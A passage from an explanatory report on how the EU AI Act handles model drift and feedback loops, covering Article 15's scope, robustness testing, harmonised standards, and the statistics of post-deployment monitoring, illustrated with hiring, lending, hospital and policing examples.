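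These duties apply whether or not the system continues to learn, so they cover a credit model that a bank trains once on loans approved by an older model. But they concern bias, not every loss of accuracy, and they apply to the data used to develop a system. If a hospital uses a fixed model whose alerts change patients' outcomes, there may be no new training data to examine.

Article 4a, added by the 2026 amendment, lets deployers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers could already do this. A bank that suspects a feedback loop is excluding an ethnic minority would struggle to check without such data. However, Article 4a does not require deployers to look for bias.

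### Which systems "continue to learn"

The Act's most direct rule on feedback loops is the last part of Article 15(4). Providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must design them to remove or minimise the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and must address any such loops with suitable measures.

Nolte and colleagues take this to cover only online learning, not offline models, which learn from a fixed dataset all at once. But they think a provider may still have to address a feedback loop in an offline system under Article 15(1) if the loop makes the system less accurate.

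AESIA extends the measures for continuous learning to systems that the provider updates by retraining. In its guide, it counts learning "in a programmed manner" from collected data or user feedback as one form of continuous learning.

The wording favours the narrower reading, because if a provider replaces a fixed model every quarter, no version learns after its release. The provider can also test each version before releasing it, which is much harder when a model changes continuously. This difference could justify a stricter rule for online learning.

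The purpose of the rule favours the broader reading, because outputs can distort later training data whether the model learns from them immediately or three months later. The line between the two methods is also hard to draw. Cursor, for example, can release a new version of its coding model every five hours. If that counts as batch retraining, a provider of a high-risk system could avoid the rule by collecting data for a few hours before each update.

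In the rule on feedback loops, "input" probably includes the data used to retrain a system, because a rule about systems that continue to learn makes little sense if it leaves out the data they learn from. However, the Act defines input data as what a system receives in order to produce an output, and defines training data separately. Taken literally, the rule might then cover a forecast that uses yesterday's arrests as input but not the labels used to retrain a hiring model.

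"Biased" is also ambiguous, since it could mean any systematic error or only unfair treatment of a group. Nolte and colleagues note that researchers usually study biased outputs in feedback loops as part of fairness, a separate field from robustness. The Commission must issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15. These could clarify such points, but only the EU's courts can settle them.

### A hiring screener retrained every quarter

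An AI system that filters job applications is high-risk under the Act. Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications a quarter and uses a screener to choose 200 people for a trial period. Half of all applicants would do the job well, with or without a degree. But the screener learned from past employees, nearly all of them graduates, and it favours applicants with degrees:

| | With a degree | Without a degree |
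|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 |
| Would do the job well | 400 | 100 |
| Advanced by the screener | 190 | 10 |
| Do well in the trial | 152 | 6 |

The screener advances 38% of the capable graduates but only 6% of the capable non-graduates. The employer then retrains it on the records of the 200 people it advanced. Only ten of them are non-graduates. Six of those ten succeeded, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to over 80%. Since 80% of the graduates it advanced succeeded, the small sample may seem to confirm that non-graduates are weaker.

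Testing is unlikely to expose the problem. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) point out in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that employers mainly observe the performance of people they hired, which doesn't justify conclusions about people they excluded. They also warn that randomly splitting one dataset into training and test cases can leave the same flaw in both. If the employer sets aside a fifth of its 200 new records for testing, on average only two of those 40 will be for non-graduates. It can still report each quarter that 79% of the people it advanced did well.

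On the narrower reading, the loop rule doesn't apply, because each version of the screener is fixed. Article 15(1) does apply, but the accuracy figures appear stable. To prove a breach, a regulator would need to show that the screener is inaccurate for the people it rejects, and nobody knows how those people would have performed. Article 15(1) may therefore cover this loop but do little about it in practice.

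Article 10(2)(f) helps to fill the gap by requiring the provider to examine each new training set for bias, and here the system's outputs clearly influence later data. But a preference for graduates is not necessarily unlawful discrimination. A regulator might have to show that it disadvantages a protected group, such as older applicants or an ethnic minority, or otherwise harms fundamental rights.

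On AESIA's broader reading, the provider has to reduce the risk of a loop from the start, before one appears in the accuracy figures. It could design the screener to advance an extra 20 non-graduates each quarter, chosen at random from those it would otherwise reject. After a year, the employer would have results for 80 of them and could estimate their success rate to within about 11 percentage points, enough to find that roughly half do well. But about 40 of the extra trials would go badly, much as random approvals in lending lead to extra defaults.

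The two readings therefore differ mainly in what someone must prove before the provider has to act. The narrower reading fits the text better, but the broader one is much more useful for systems like this screener. A provider unsure which reading a court would adopt has good reason to follow the broader one.

Even then, the provider has to choose a measure that works, and a measure intended to counter drift could create selective labels. In AESIA's example of a system that detects false crime reports, police officers correct the system's errors, and the provider can use these corrections in later training. But officers will mostly find errors in the cases they investigate. If the system labels a genuine complaint as false and nobody looks into it, no correction enters the training data.

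Neither reading of the loop rule covers a fixed model that nobody retrains, so hospital alerts from such a model fall under Article 15(1), which requires consistent performance. When treatment prevents the events that a good model predicted, the model looks worse in the hospital's records. A model that helps patients could therefore appear to breach Article 15(1). A standard for consistent performance would have to allow for the effects of treatment.

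### What robustness tests measure

Researchers typically test robustness by comparing a model's accuracy on ordinary test data with its accuracy on altered data:

loss of accuracy = accuracy on ordinary data − accuracy on altered data

According to Nolte and colleagues, a model is more robust when its accuracy differs less between the original and altered data. A more robust model isn't necessarily better. A model whose accuracy falls from 92% to 85% on altered data is less robust by this measure than one whose accuracy falls from 75% to 73%, but it is still far more accurate on that data.

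Nolte and colleagues warn that a model may also appear more robust under some metrics than under others. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease. On ordinary data, a model finds 40 of them and raises 60 false alarms. On altered data, it finds only 20 and raises 40 false alarms. Its accuracy is 93% both times, because the 20 fewer false alarms offset the 20 additional missed cases. But the share of sick patients it finds drops from 80% to 40%. A provider that chose accuracy as its metric could therefore report no loss of robustness.

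Some tests check local robustness by making small changes to individual inputs. For the false-report system, AESIA describes a test that randomly replaces 5% of the words in a complaint and checks whether the classification stays the same. Similarly, an image model that recognises a car should still recognise it when the picture is rotated by five degrees. The results of these tests hold only for inputs close to the examples tested. Global robustness means that a property holds for every valid input, which is harder to prove.

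Other tests use a whole dataset from different conditions, such as scans from another hospital or loan applications from a later year. These tests are closer to real drift and can show how a model performs under a change that has already happened somewhere or that the developer has anticipated.

Both types of test miss feedback loops because the test data are the same whatever the model does. In the notation of the credit section, these tests measure a model θ on a fixed distribution D, but in a feedback loop the data come from D(θ), which depends on the model. For example, a test can show that the hiring screener gives a CV the same score after someone rewords it, but not that the screener's decisions will leave next quarter's training data with only ten non-graduates. WILDS, a 2020 paper that introduced a collection of datasets for testing models on real-world shifts, acknowledges this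 limitation in its own benchmark.

To test for a feedback loop, a provider has to let the model's outputs affect what happens next. It can do this in a simulation, but the result then depends on its assumptions about how people will respond, as in the lending and policing studies. Testing in real-world conditions avoids those assumptions, and Article 9 allows it but doesn't require it. A short trial could still miss a loop that takes years to develop.

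### General standards or standards for each use

Article 15 contains no thresholds or test methods, so much depends on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. According to the European Commission, a system is presumed to meet a legal requirement if it complies with a harmonised standard cited for that requirement in the EU's Official Journal. Public authorities then have to prove that the system does not meet the requirement. If a standard tests only for altered inputs, a provider could gain this presumption without checking for feedback loops.

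*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that general standards cannot give providers enough guidance. A robustness test has to specify which aspect of performance should remain stable ("robustness of what") and which changes the system should withstand ("robustness to what"). Both depend on the use, the data and the type of model.

A filter that selects safe videos for children should let very little harmful material through, even if it also blocks some harmless videos. A shop that wants to catch most thieves may accept more false alarms. The input changes a system must handle also depend on its use. A medical imaging system may need to cope with different scanners and radiation doses, while a text system has to handle spelling mistakes and unfamiliar phrasing. Tamponi and colleagues conclude that an instruction such as "robust to dissimilar inputs" is too vague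 to test.

They criticise the existing international standards on similar grounds. When they wrote, European standards bodies had adopted only one on robustness, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, which gives an overview of ways to assess neural networks. A planned addition, ISO/IEC 24029-3, should include tests and metrics, but it too would cover only neural networks. That would leave out the logistic regressions and decision trees that are common in the hospital and lending cases.

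There is also a good case for general standards. The Act covers far more uses than standards bodies could address one by one, and a provider with an unusual product still needs some guidance. Common terms and methods make it easier for regulators to compare systems and for companies that work in several industries to train staff. Separate standards would take longer to write and could contradict one another. The delay would be a serious problem, since the late arrival of the general standards was already one of the European Union's reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

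Tamponi and colleagues would keep general standards for shared principles and terms, and use standards for particular fields to identify the main risks and suitable tests. A regularly updated collection of benchmarks and good practice would help both kinds of standard keep up with new technology. The 2026 amendment takes a small step in this direction by requiring the Commission to request standards that help providers comply with the AI Act and existing product laws together.

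Feedback loops strengthen the case for specific standards. A lender can approve a few rejected applicants at random, but a hospital that withholds alerts at random may harm patients. A general standard could require every provider to look for loops, but the remedy would have to depend on the use. The scheme that Tamponi and colleagues propose wouldn't achieve this automatically, because they define robustness as stable performance when inputs change. Whoever writes the standard would have to add the system's own decisions to the list of things that can change inputs.

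### Dates and draft standards

The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026 for most listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Union cited the late standards, as well as delays in issuing guidance and setting up national authorities.

High-risk systems released before those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers new copies of the same model. A bank could keep using a credit model released in 2027 without meeting Article 15, even though drift is a particular concern with old models. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

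The rules for medical devices could also become lighter. By August 2027 the Commission must decide where to limit Articles 9 to 15 for products whose own safety laws offer at least equivalent protection. Under the amendment, these limits may not reduce the overall level of protection. It therefore matters to hospitals whether existing device law offers equivalent protection against drift.

The main standard for Article 15, prEN 18229-2 on accuracy and robustness, is still a draft. DIN, Germany's national standards body, gives the draft's date as January 2027 on its project page *AI trustworthiness framework*. The page describes the standard as not specific to any sector. That description is weak evidence of what the standard contains, because it gives the subject as transparency and may belong to another part of the series.

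Work on two further parts of the same series began on 4 August 2026. DIN lists Part 4 as a project on accuracy alone and Part 5 as one on robustness alone. They may eventually replace the combined draft or add to it. Either outcome would be consistent with the fact that the European Commission originally requested accuracy and robustness as separate subjects.

The European Commission expected the first harmonised standards for the Act to appear in 2026. It would then review them before citing them in the Official Journal. Providers can already use a draft standard as a guide, but doing so gives them no presumption of compliance.

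### Which systems Article 15 covers

A hospital model can be high-risk because it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and must pass an assessment by an outside body. It can also be high-risk because it sorts patients in emergency care, which the Act lists as a high-risk use. A model that only schedules routine appointments would probably meet neither condition.

For police forces, the Act lists as high-risk those systems that assess a person's risk of offending or becoming a victim, and those that profile people during investigations. Software that only forecasts where crime will occur is not on the list, so Article 15 generally wouldn't apply to patrol loops like those in Oakland or Los Angeles if a European force used the same software. Systems that prioritise emergency calls for police are high-risk, but planning routine patrols is a different task.

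Credit scoring is high-risk under the Act only when it evaluates individuals, not companies, and the Act expressly excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. Providers of systems on the Act's high-risk list can sometimes claim an exemption if the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task. The exemption is unavailable for systems that profile people, which will rule it out for most credit models and hiring screeners.

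Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider intends, including what the provider promises in instructions and advertising. A general chatbot is therefore not high-risk merely because people ask it for medical or financial advice, and the GPT-4o update would have been outside Article 15 even if the rules had already applied.

Article 15 covers complete AI systems, not the general-purpose models that companies build into them, which have separate rules in another chapter of the Act. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026) explains that when a hiring system is built on another company's model, the provider of the hiring system is responsible for meeting the high-risk requirements. The provider may struggle to get the technical information it needs to prove compliance. The Act requires a written agreement between the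 two companies on information and technical access, but the provider may still be unable to check how much AI-generated text went into the model's training data.

| System | Does Article 15 apply? | Reason | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital model that is a medical device | Yes, if it needs an outside assessment | Regulated product | 2 August 2028 |
| Emergency patient triage | Yes | Listed use | 2 December 2027 |
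| Area-based crime forecasting | Generally no | Not a listed use | None |
| Police assessment of a person's risk of offending | Yes, where the law permits it | Listed use | 2 December 2027 |
| Credit scoring of individuals | Yes | Listed use | 2 December 2027 |
| Hiring screener | Yes | Listed use | 2 December 2027 |
| General chatbot | No, unless the provider intends it for a high-risk use | Depends on intended purpose | Depends on the use |
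| General-purpose model | No, but it applies to a high-risk system built on the model | Separate rules for models | Depends on the system |

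## What monitoring after deployment can detect

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep checking them after release, which it calls post-market monitoring. These checks can catch changes that nobody foresaw during development. But to tell whether a system still works, someone has to compare its outputs with what actually happened, and the provider often has to get both from the deployer.

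### The provider's duty

Under Article 72 (current wording on the European Commission's *Article 72* page), a provider must set up a monitoring system proportionate to the risks. The provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, so waiting for complaints is not enough. The data must allow the provider to judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, including those in Article 15. A provider that declared an accuracy of 90% therefore needs a way to check whether the system is still that accurate.

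The provider must base its monitoring on a written plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. The Commission must issue guidance with a template for these plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the high-risk rules begin to apply. The Act itself does not specify how often to test, how many labels to collect or how large a fall in accuracy should trigger action. Banks and makers of regulated products that already monitor their systems under other laws can add the missing elements to their existing plans.

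Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems. This could matter in hospitals, since Vaid and colleagues found in simulations that two models used at the same time lowered each other's accuracy. But the provider of one model may not know that a hospital also uses another.

The duty does not extend to sensitive operational data held by police forces and other law enforcement authorities. The Act's definition, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, covers data about preventing, detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes if disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. This does not include everything a force records, since disclosing last year's total patrol hours, for example, would seldom jeopardise a prosecution. But disclosing whom officers investigated and what they found might jeopardise one, and a provider would need those records to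 check a model that predicts offending.

The 2026 amendment postponed the rules on logs and deployers along with Article 15, but not Articles 72 and 73, which have formally applied since August 2026. Those two articles probably have no practical effect yet, because the amendment also postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. The exemption for systems released before the new dates also covers monitoring, so the duty to monitor may never apply to some of the oldest models.

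### Logs and the deployer's part

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems. These include the times of each use and the names of the people who verified a match. The Act does not require other systems to log outcomes. A hiring screener's log could record every application and score, but not how well the successful applicants later performed.

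*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even a complete record of inputs, outputs and errors is not enough where people and AI work together, because many failures come from how staff delegate to a system and oversee it. With the sepsis alerts, for example, a log that shows an alert but not whether a doctor acted on it can't distinguish a false alarm from a prevented case.

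The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out deployers' own duties. They must monitor the system according to its instructions for use and, where relevant, inform the provider. If they have reason to think that it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using it. A deployer that controls the input data must also ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This is the closest the Act comes to a rule on input shift, and would be relevant if, say, a hospital began to use a model built for adults on teenagers.

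Deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Six months can be too short to judge accuracy. An employer that assesses new staff after a year can't compare the results with the screening system's predictions if it deleted the logs after six months. It should arguably keep them longer, though data protection law may limit how long. Providers must also keep logs, but only those they control, according to *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a reprint of the Act's rules.

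| Data | Who usually has them | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and original test results | Provider | Deployers may see only the declared accuracy |
| Inputs and outputs in use | Deployer, or the provider if it hosts the system | The holder may delete them before outcomes are known |
| What staff did after each output | Deployer | Often nobody records it |
| True outcomes | Deployer, another organisation or nobody | Labels arrive late or never |
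| Performance at other sites | Provider | Depends on what deployers share |

Article 72 mentions data that deployers "may" provide, but neither it nor Article 26 clearly entitles the provider to data on every outcome. A company like Epic would therefore have to negotiate contracts that give it access to hospitals' records.

### Incident reports

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the national authorities. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Article 73* page lists a general deadline of 15 days after the provider learns of an incident, with shorter deadlines of ten days for a death and two days for disruption of critical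 infrastructure or a widespread infringement. For medical devices, the Act requires reports only of incidents that breach fundamental rights.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts a significant drop in accuracy as an incident or malfunction, along with a system's failure to perform as stated in its technical documentation. Severe drift is therefore a malfunction, but the provider has to report it only if serious harm follows. For breaches of fundamental rights, the draft covers only significant interference on a large scale, such as a credit model that excludes people who live in certain neighbourhoods.

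Incident reports are a poor way to detect a gradual decline in accuracy. Suppose a diagnostic system's accuracy falls from 90% to 87%. It now makes 130 errors per 1,000 patients instead of 100, but nobody can tell which 30 are the extra ones. A single report of a death caused by an error doesn't reveal the decline, because errors could also cause deaths before it. The decline becomes visible only if someone tracks the number of reports per patient over time.

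After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. The draft guidance gives overwriting training data as an example of such a change. A provider that retrains immediately to fix a fault could therefore destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

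Two other provisions could help with failures that do not reduce accuracy. Article 85 lets anyone who has grounds to suspect an infringement complain to the authorities. Under Article 82, the authorities can demand action against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers people. Article 82 might apply to a model like the one in the radiotherapy example, which became more accurate as it harmed patients. The authorities would still need evidence of the harm from a source other than accuracy figures.

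### Changes in the inputs

The quickest check compares the inputs a system now receives with those it received before, since this needs no labels. Lenders often use the population stability index (PSI). They sort cases into categories, and compare each category's old share b with its new share a:

PSI = Σ (a − b) × ln(a/b)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If the mix of two groups moves from 50/50 to 70/30, then

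PSI = 0.2 × ln(0.7/0.5) − 0.2 × ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.067 + 0.102 ≈ 0.17

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change, one between 0.1 and 0.25 deserves a closer look, and one above 0.25 is a major shift.

An alarm does not necessarily mean that the system has become less accurate. Suppose one of two groups grows from 50% to 70% of cases. If the model is right 95% of the time for that group and 75% of the time for the other, overall accuracy rises from 85% to 89%. If the model is equally accurate for both groups, overall accuracy stays the same.

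A model can also lose accuracy without triggering a drift alarm. In the lending example at the start, the share of self-employed applicants rose from 10% to 40%, which gives a PSI of 0.54 and lowered accuracy by six points. The slump in the building trade then lowered accuracy by another six points, but the PSI stayed at 0.54 because the slump changed the applicants' risk and not their share. If the slump had happened alone, the PSI would have been zero.

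A lender that calculates the PSI separately for each input can also miss a change in how inputs combine. For example, the share of applicants who are young and the share who are self-employed may both stay at half while young applicants go from mostly salaried to mostly self-employed. The PSI for each input is then zero, even though the model now scores many young, self-employed applicants, who used to be rare.

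The rule of thumb also doesn't adjust for the number of cases. If a lender sorts 100 new applicants into ten equally common bands, chance alone gives an average PSI of about 0.09, and roughly a third of such samples exceed 0.1 without any real change. Statistical tests account for sample size, but in large samples they detect changes too small to matter. With a million applicants in each period, a rise in one group's share from 50% to 50.2% is statistically significant, although its PSI is only 0.00002 and hardly any model would be affected.

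*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* proposes separate tests for whether the data have changed and whether performance has fallen, and lists several methods for comparing data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, is a general-purpose test for a single variable. The Anderson–Darling test is better at detecting changes in rare values. Maximum mean discrepancy can compare many variables at once, but the result depends on how the analyst measures similarity between cases. With many variables, all such tests need more data and may have little power to detect a change.

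### Counting errors

When labels are available, the direct approach is to count errors. Suppose a system was 90% accurate at release, and the provider wants to know whether accuracy has fallen to 87%. It chooses a significance level of 5%, so that a system that is still 90% accurate has a 5% chance of setting off an alarm. It also wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it has happened. The number of labelled cases it needs is

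n = [1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.84 × √(0.87 × 0.13)]² / 0.03² ≈ 840

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the chosen significance level and power. If a group makes up 5% of users, the provider needs about 16,800 cases in all to get 840 from that group.

| Accuracy falls from 90% to | Labelled cases needed | Total cases needed to check a group that makes up 5% of users |
|---|---|---|
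| 80% | 86 | 1,700 |
| 85% | 320 | 6,300 |
| 87% | 840 | 16,800 |
| 89% | 7,250 | 145,000 |

These figures treat the original 90% as exact. A provider that estimated it from a test set of limited size needs more cases. With equally large samples from before and after release, detecting a fall of three percentage points takes about 1,770 cases in each sample.

Monitoring also requires more data when the outcome is rare. Only 7% of the hospital stays in the 2021 Michigan study involved sepsis, so a hospital would need 12,000 stays to get 840 sepsis cases. A small hospital that can label 70 cases a month takes a year to reach 840. Fifty such hospitals together collect 3,500 a month, which is a strong argument for sharing data with the provider if the decline affects them all, but pooling would hide a decline at only one hospital.

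A fault that severely affects a small group is easier to find by checking that group than by checking all users together. Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 70% for 5% of users and stays the same for the rest. Overall accuracy drops by one point, which takes 7,250 labels to detect, but about 25 labels from the affected group are enough to detect the drop there. The provider must know which group to examine, though, and if it searches through many groups, some will look bad by chance.

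Monitoring that always compares each period with the previous one can miss gradual drift altogether. If accuracy falls by half a point a month, a provider needs around 29,000 labels to detect the change from one month to the next. After a year, accuracy is six points below the original figure, and a provider that compares against that figure needs only about 220 labels to detect the decline.

Some declines are too small to matter. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring* proposes that users set a tolerance in advance, so that the test raises an alarm only when performance has fallen by more than that amount. This reduces pointless alarms but requires more evidence. If the tolerance is two points and accuracy has fallen by three, the test has to detect a one-point difference rather than a three-point one, which takes about ten times as many labels.

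### Estimates without labels

If outcomes take 90 days to arrive, the provider can't use them to detect a fall in accuracy until at least 90 days after it begins. In the meantime, the provider can monitor the model's outputs. Guan and colleagues mention tracking how confident a model is, how often it predicts each class and how stable its predictions are.

A model's confidence can also give an estimate of its accuracy. If the model is well calibrated, its average confidence equals its expected accuracy. Suppose the lending model is 95% confident about salaried applicants and 75% confident about self-employed ones. The estimate then follows the input shift exactly:

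| Situation | Average confidence | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| At release | 93% | 93% |
| After input shift | 87% | 87% |
| After concept drift as well | 87% | 81% |

The method fails in the last row because the model calculates its confidence from the inputs, and the slump in the building trade did not change them. An estimate that assumes the old link between inputs and outcomes still holds cannot detect that the link has changed.

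Even under input shift, confidence-based estimates are reliable only if the model's confidence is accurate for the new cases. A model may be well calibrated overall but overconfident about a small group, and the estimates get worse if that group grows. Inputs far outside the training data are a particular problem. Guan and colleagues warn that an extreme laboratory result or an unreadable image can produce a confident but wrong prediction. These estimates are most useful as an early warning, which the provider later checks against real labels.

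### False alarms from repeated tests

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time someone runs it on new data. If a provider tests a stable system every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. With weekly tests it is 93%. A provider that checks 20 groups every month runs 240 tests a year and should expect about 12 false alarms. Staff who have investigated a dozen false alarms may well ignore the next alarm.

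A stricter significance level reduces false alarms but requires more labels. The provider could keep the chance of any false alarm among the 240 tests below 5% by dividing 5% by 240, which gives a level of about 0.02% for each test. Detecting a fall from 90% to 87% with the same power then takes about 2,200 labels per test instead of 840.

Sequential tests let the provider check the evidence after every case without this build-up of false alarms. One version keeps a running score, which starts at 1. It compares how probable each result would be at an accuracy of 87% and at 90%:

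after an error, multiply the score by 0.13/0.10 = 1.3

after a correct prediction, multiply it by 0.87/0.90 ≈ 0.967

If the system is still 90% accurate, the average multiplier is 0.10 × 1.3 + 0.90 × 0.967 = 1, so the score does not rise on average. By a theorem in probability, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the monitoring lasts. The provider can therefore raise an alarm at 20 and keep the risk of a false alarm within that limit.

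The score takes somewhat more than 650 cases on average to reach 20 if accuracy is 87% from the start, but only about 120 if accuracy is 80%. The provider doesn't have to wait for a fixed sample while a severe fault harms people, though an unlucky run can take much longer than average.

This simple version is slow to detect a later problem if the system works well at first, because the score falls during the good period and has to climb back. A CUSUM chart, another sequential method, avoids this by not letting the score fall below its starting value. It detects a late change faster, but because it keeps restarting, it will eventually produce a false alarm, so its users choose an acceptable average time between false alarms.

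*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring* describes a study that used CUSUM charts to track changes in the inputs of medical AI. It also recommends methods that limit the share of alarms that are false when many monitors run at once. None of these methods can correct wrong labels.

### When the system affects its own labels

All the tests so far assume that the labels are independent evidence about the system. In a feedback loop they aren't, because in a hospital, treatment can prevent the predicted event, and a lender sees repayment only for the loans it grants. More labels of the same kind don't help, since even 16,800 results for applicants whom the hiring screener advanced would contain no information about the capable people it rejected.

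Feedback loops also make the original accuracy figure less useful as a baseline. That figure comes from data the system had not yet influenced, so comparing it with a later one can't separate the system's effect from that of a new treatment or a recession.

A system's outputs may reveal signs of a feedback loop even without labels. If non-graduates make up 20% of applicants but only 5% of the people an employer's screener advances, the employer can check whether the 5% shrinks after each round of retraining. A police force can track each district's share of patrols in the same way. A steady movement in one direction is a reason to investigate, but not proof of a loop, since a real change in applicants or crime could also cause it. In the urn model, patrols could also settle at an arbitrary split, which a monitor that looks only for continuing change would miss.

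### Random audits and comparison groups

In a random audit, someone checks a random sample of cases regardless of what the system decided about them. Suppose the system for detecting false crime reports in AESIA's guide labels 2,000 complaints as false, and nobody investigates them. The police then pick 200 of these at random, investigate them fully and find that 20 were genuine. The error rate among the 2,000 is therefore about 10%, plus or minus four percentage points, so around 200 genuine complaints went unanswered.

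An audit works when people can establish the truth after the system has decided. Specialists can re-read a scan, and an investigator can reopen a complaint. But an auditor can't find out whether a patient who received early treatment would otherwise have deteriorated. For that, the provider needs a comparison group in which the system's outputs don't affect treatment.

Suppose 40% of a model's alerts were right when it was new. Two years later, 20% are right at hospitals where doctors see the alerts, and 35% are right at similar hospitals where the model runs silently, with its alerts hidden from doctors. The five-point fall at the silent hospitals is a sign of drift, because nobody there acted on the predictions. The additional 15-point fall at the other hospitals is probably the effect of doctors treating patients in response to the alerts. Without the silent hospitals for comparison, the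 whole 20-point fall might have looked like decay in the model.

A comparison group can also show whether the system benefits people, but this usually takes many cases. Researchers need about 8,200 patients per group to detect a reduction in bad outcomes from 6% to 5% with the same significance level and power as before. They need more if they assign whole hospitals to groups, because patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes.

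The groups must also have separate records, which the Los Angeles policing trial lacked. To measure a feedback loop, a police force would have to use the algorithm and the analysts in different areas long enough for each to build up its own data.

Article 72 doesn't mention random audits or comparison groups. Its requirement to collect data "actively" could support an audit, but it probably doesn't require experiments on patients or borrowers. The Commission's template might recommend audits for systems whose decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees.

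### A sensor system retested after 34 months

Even a well-documented fall in performance can be hard to interpret. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (Platte, Thomanek and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of models that work out a person's location underground from a smartphone's readings of small local distortions in the Earth's magnetic field. The researchers trained the models in an old German silver mine and took them back, unchanged, 34 months later.

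They measured precision, which is the share of predictions of a given location that are right, averaged over all locations. For the best type of input, median precision had been 0.656 in the original tests. In the retest it was 0.187. Platte and colleagues split this fall of 47 percentage points into three parts:

| Part of the fall | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Locations that were no longer accessible and so scored zero | 23.5 |
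| Confusion with a neighbouring section of the mine | 21.4 |
| Remainder | 2.1 |

Half of the fall therefore came from the measure. Only 42 of the 95 original locations, which the models distinguish by walking direction, were still accessible. Some of the confusion between neighbouring sections may also be an artefact, because the original markers were gone and the researchers had to reconstruct their positions. Tolerating near misses allows for this, but it also rewards lucky guesses. Platte and colleagues conclude that the real change in the magnetic signals accounts for between 2.1 and 23.4 points of the fall, and that only the upper limit is defensible.

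The retest also used a newer phone and a person whose recordings were not in the training data, so time was not the only difference. Even in the original data, models with matching settings had a median precision of 0.99 when the researchers split the recordings at random, but only 0.53 on a new person and phone. Much of the gap between a good test score and performance in use can therefore exist on the first day, before any drift.

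A single measure could also have misled the researchers in the retest. One type of model had a precision of 0.355 on the accessible locations, slightly better than two others. But 41% of its predictions were for places that were no longer accessible, and the precision figure excluded them. The retest happened only once, so it can't show when performance fell. Regular monitoring might have distinguished a sudden drop caused by the new phone from a gradual decline as the mine changed.

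### Monitoring in practice

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring* cites a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration included a plan for surveillance after deployment. Some hospitals and companies may monitor tools without a registered plan, so the figure doesn't measure how many tools go unchecked. The paper describes existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive, with clinicians checking average performance. Significant harm may already have occurred by the time they notice a decline.

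Developers can change a language model while a hospital is using it. Guan and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4 answered the same radiology exam questions several months apart and chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Ordinary randomness may explain some of the difference, but a hospital that had validated the earlier model could not assume that the validation results still applied.

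Large AI companies can also miss faults, even though they have more data and staff than most hospitals. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently made Claude models' answers worse between August and early September 2025. Users began to complain in early August, but their reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

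These were software faults, not drift or a feedback loop, but they are relevant because monitoring has to detect a problem before anyone can find its cause. Anthropic normally relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. Its evaluations missed the problems users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Each bug also produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. Privacy controls protected users by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, but this made the faults harder to reproduce.

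According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), users of Anthropic's coding tool complained about its quality for six weeks. Three unrelated product changes in March and April 2026 caused the problems, and each affected a different share of users on a different schedule. The underlying model had not changed, so testing it alone would not have revealed the problems.

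Complaints were an important early signal of problems with Michigan's sepsis alerts and the GPT-4o update. People notice problems that no one has designed a test for. But they complain only about problems they can see, as nurses can when alerts become unmanageable. A rejected borrower has no way of knowing that the model has become less accurate for people like them.

In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), held three workshops with practitioners on monitoring deployed AI and reviewed the literature. The resulting report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST, 2026), lists gaps and open questions but sets no requirements. According to a summary by the consultancy iason, the difficulties include detecting drift, obtaining reliable labels, combining logs from separate systems and understanding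 feedback loops between people and AI. NIST also records repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring.

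## Retraining as a regulated change in the EU and the US

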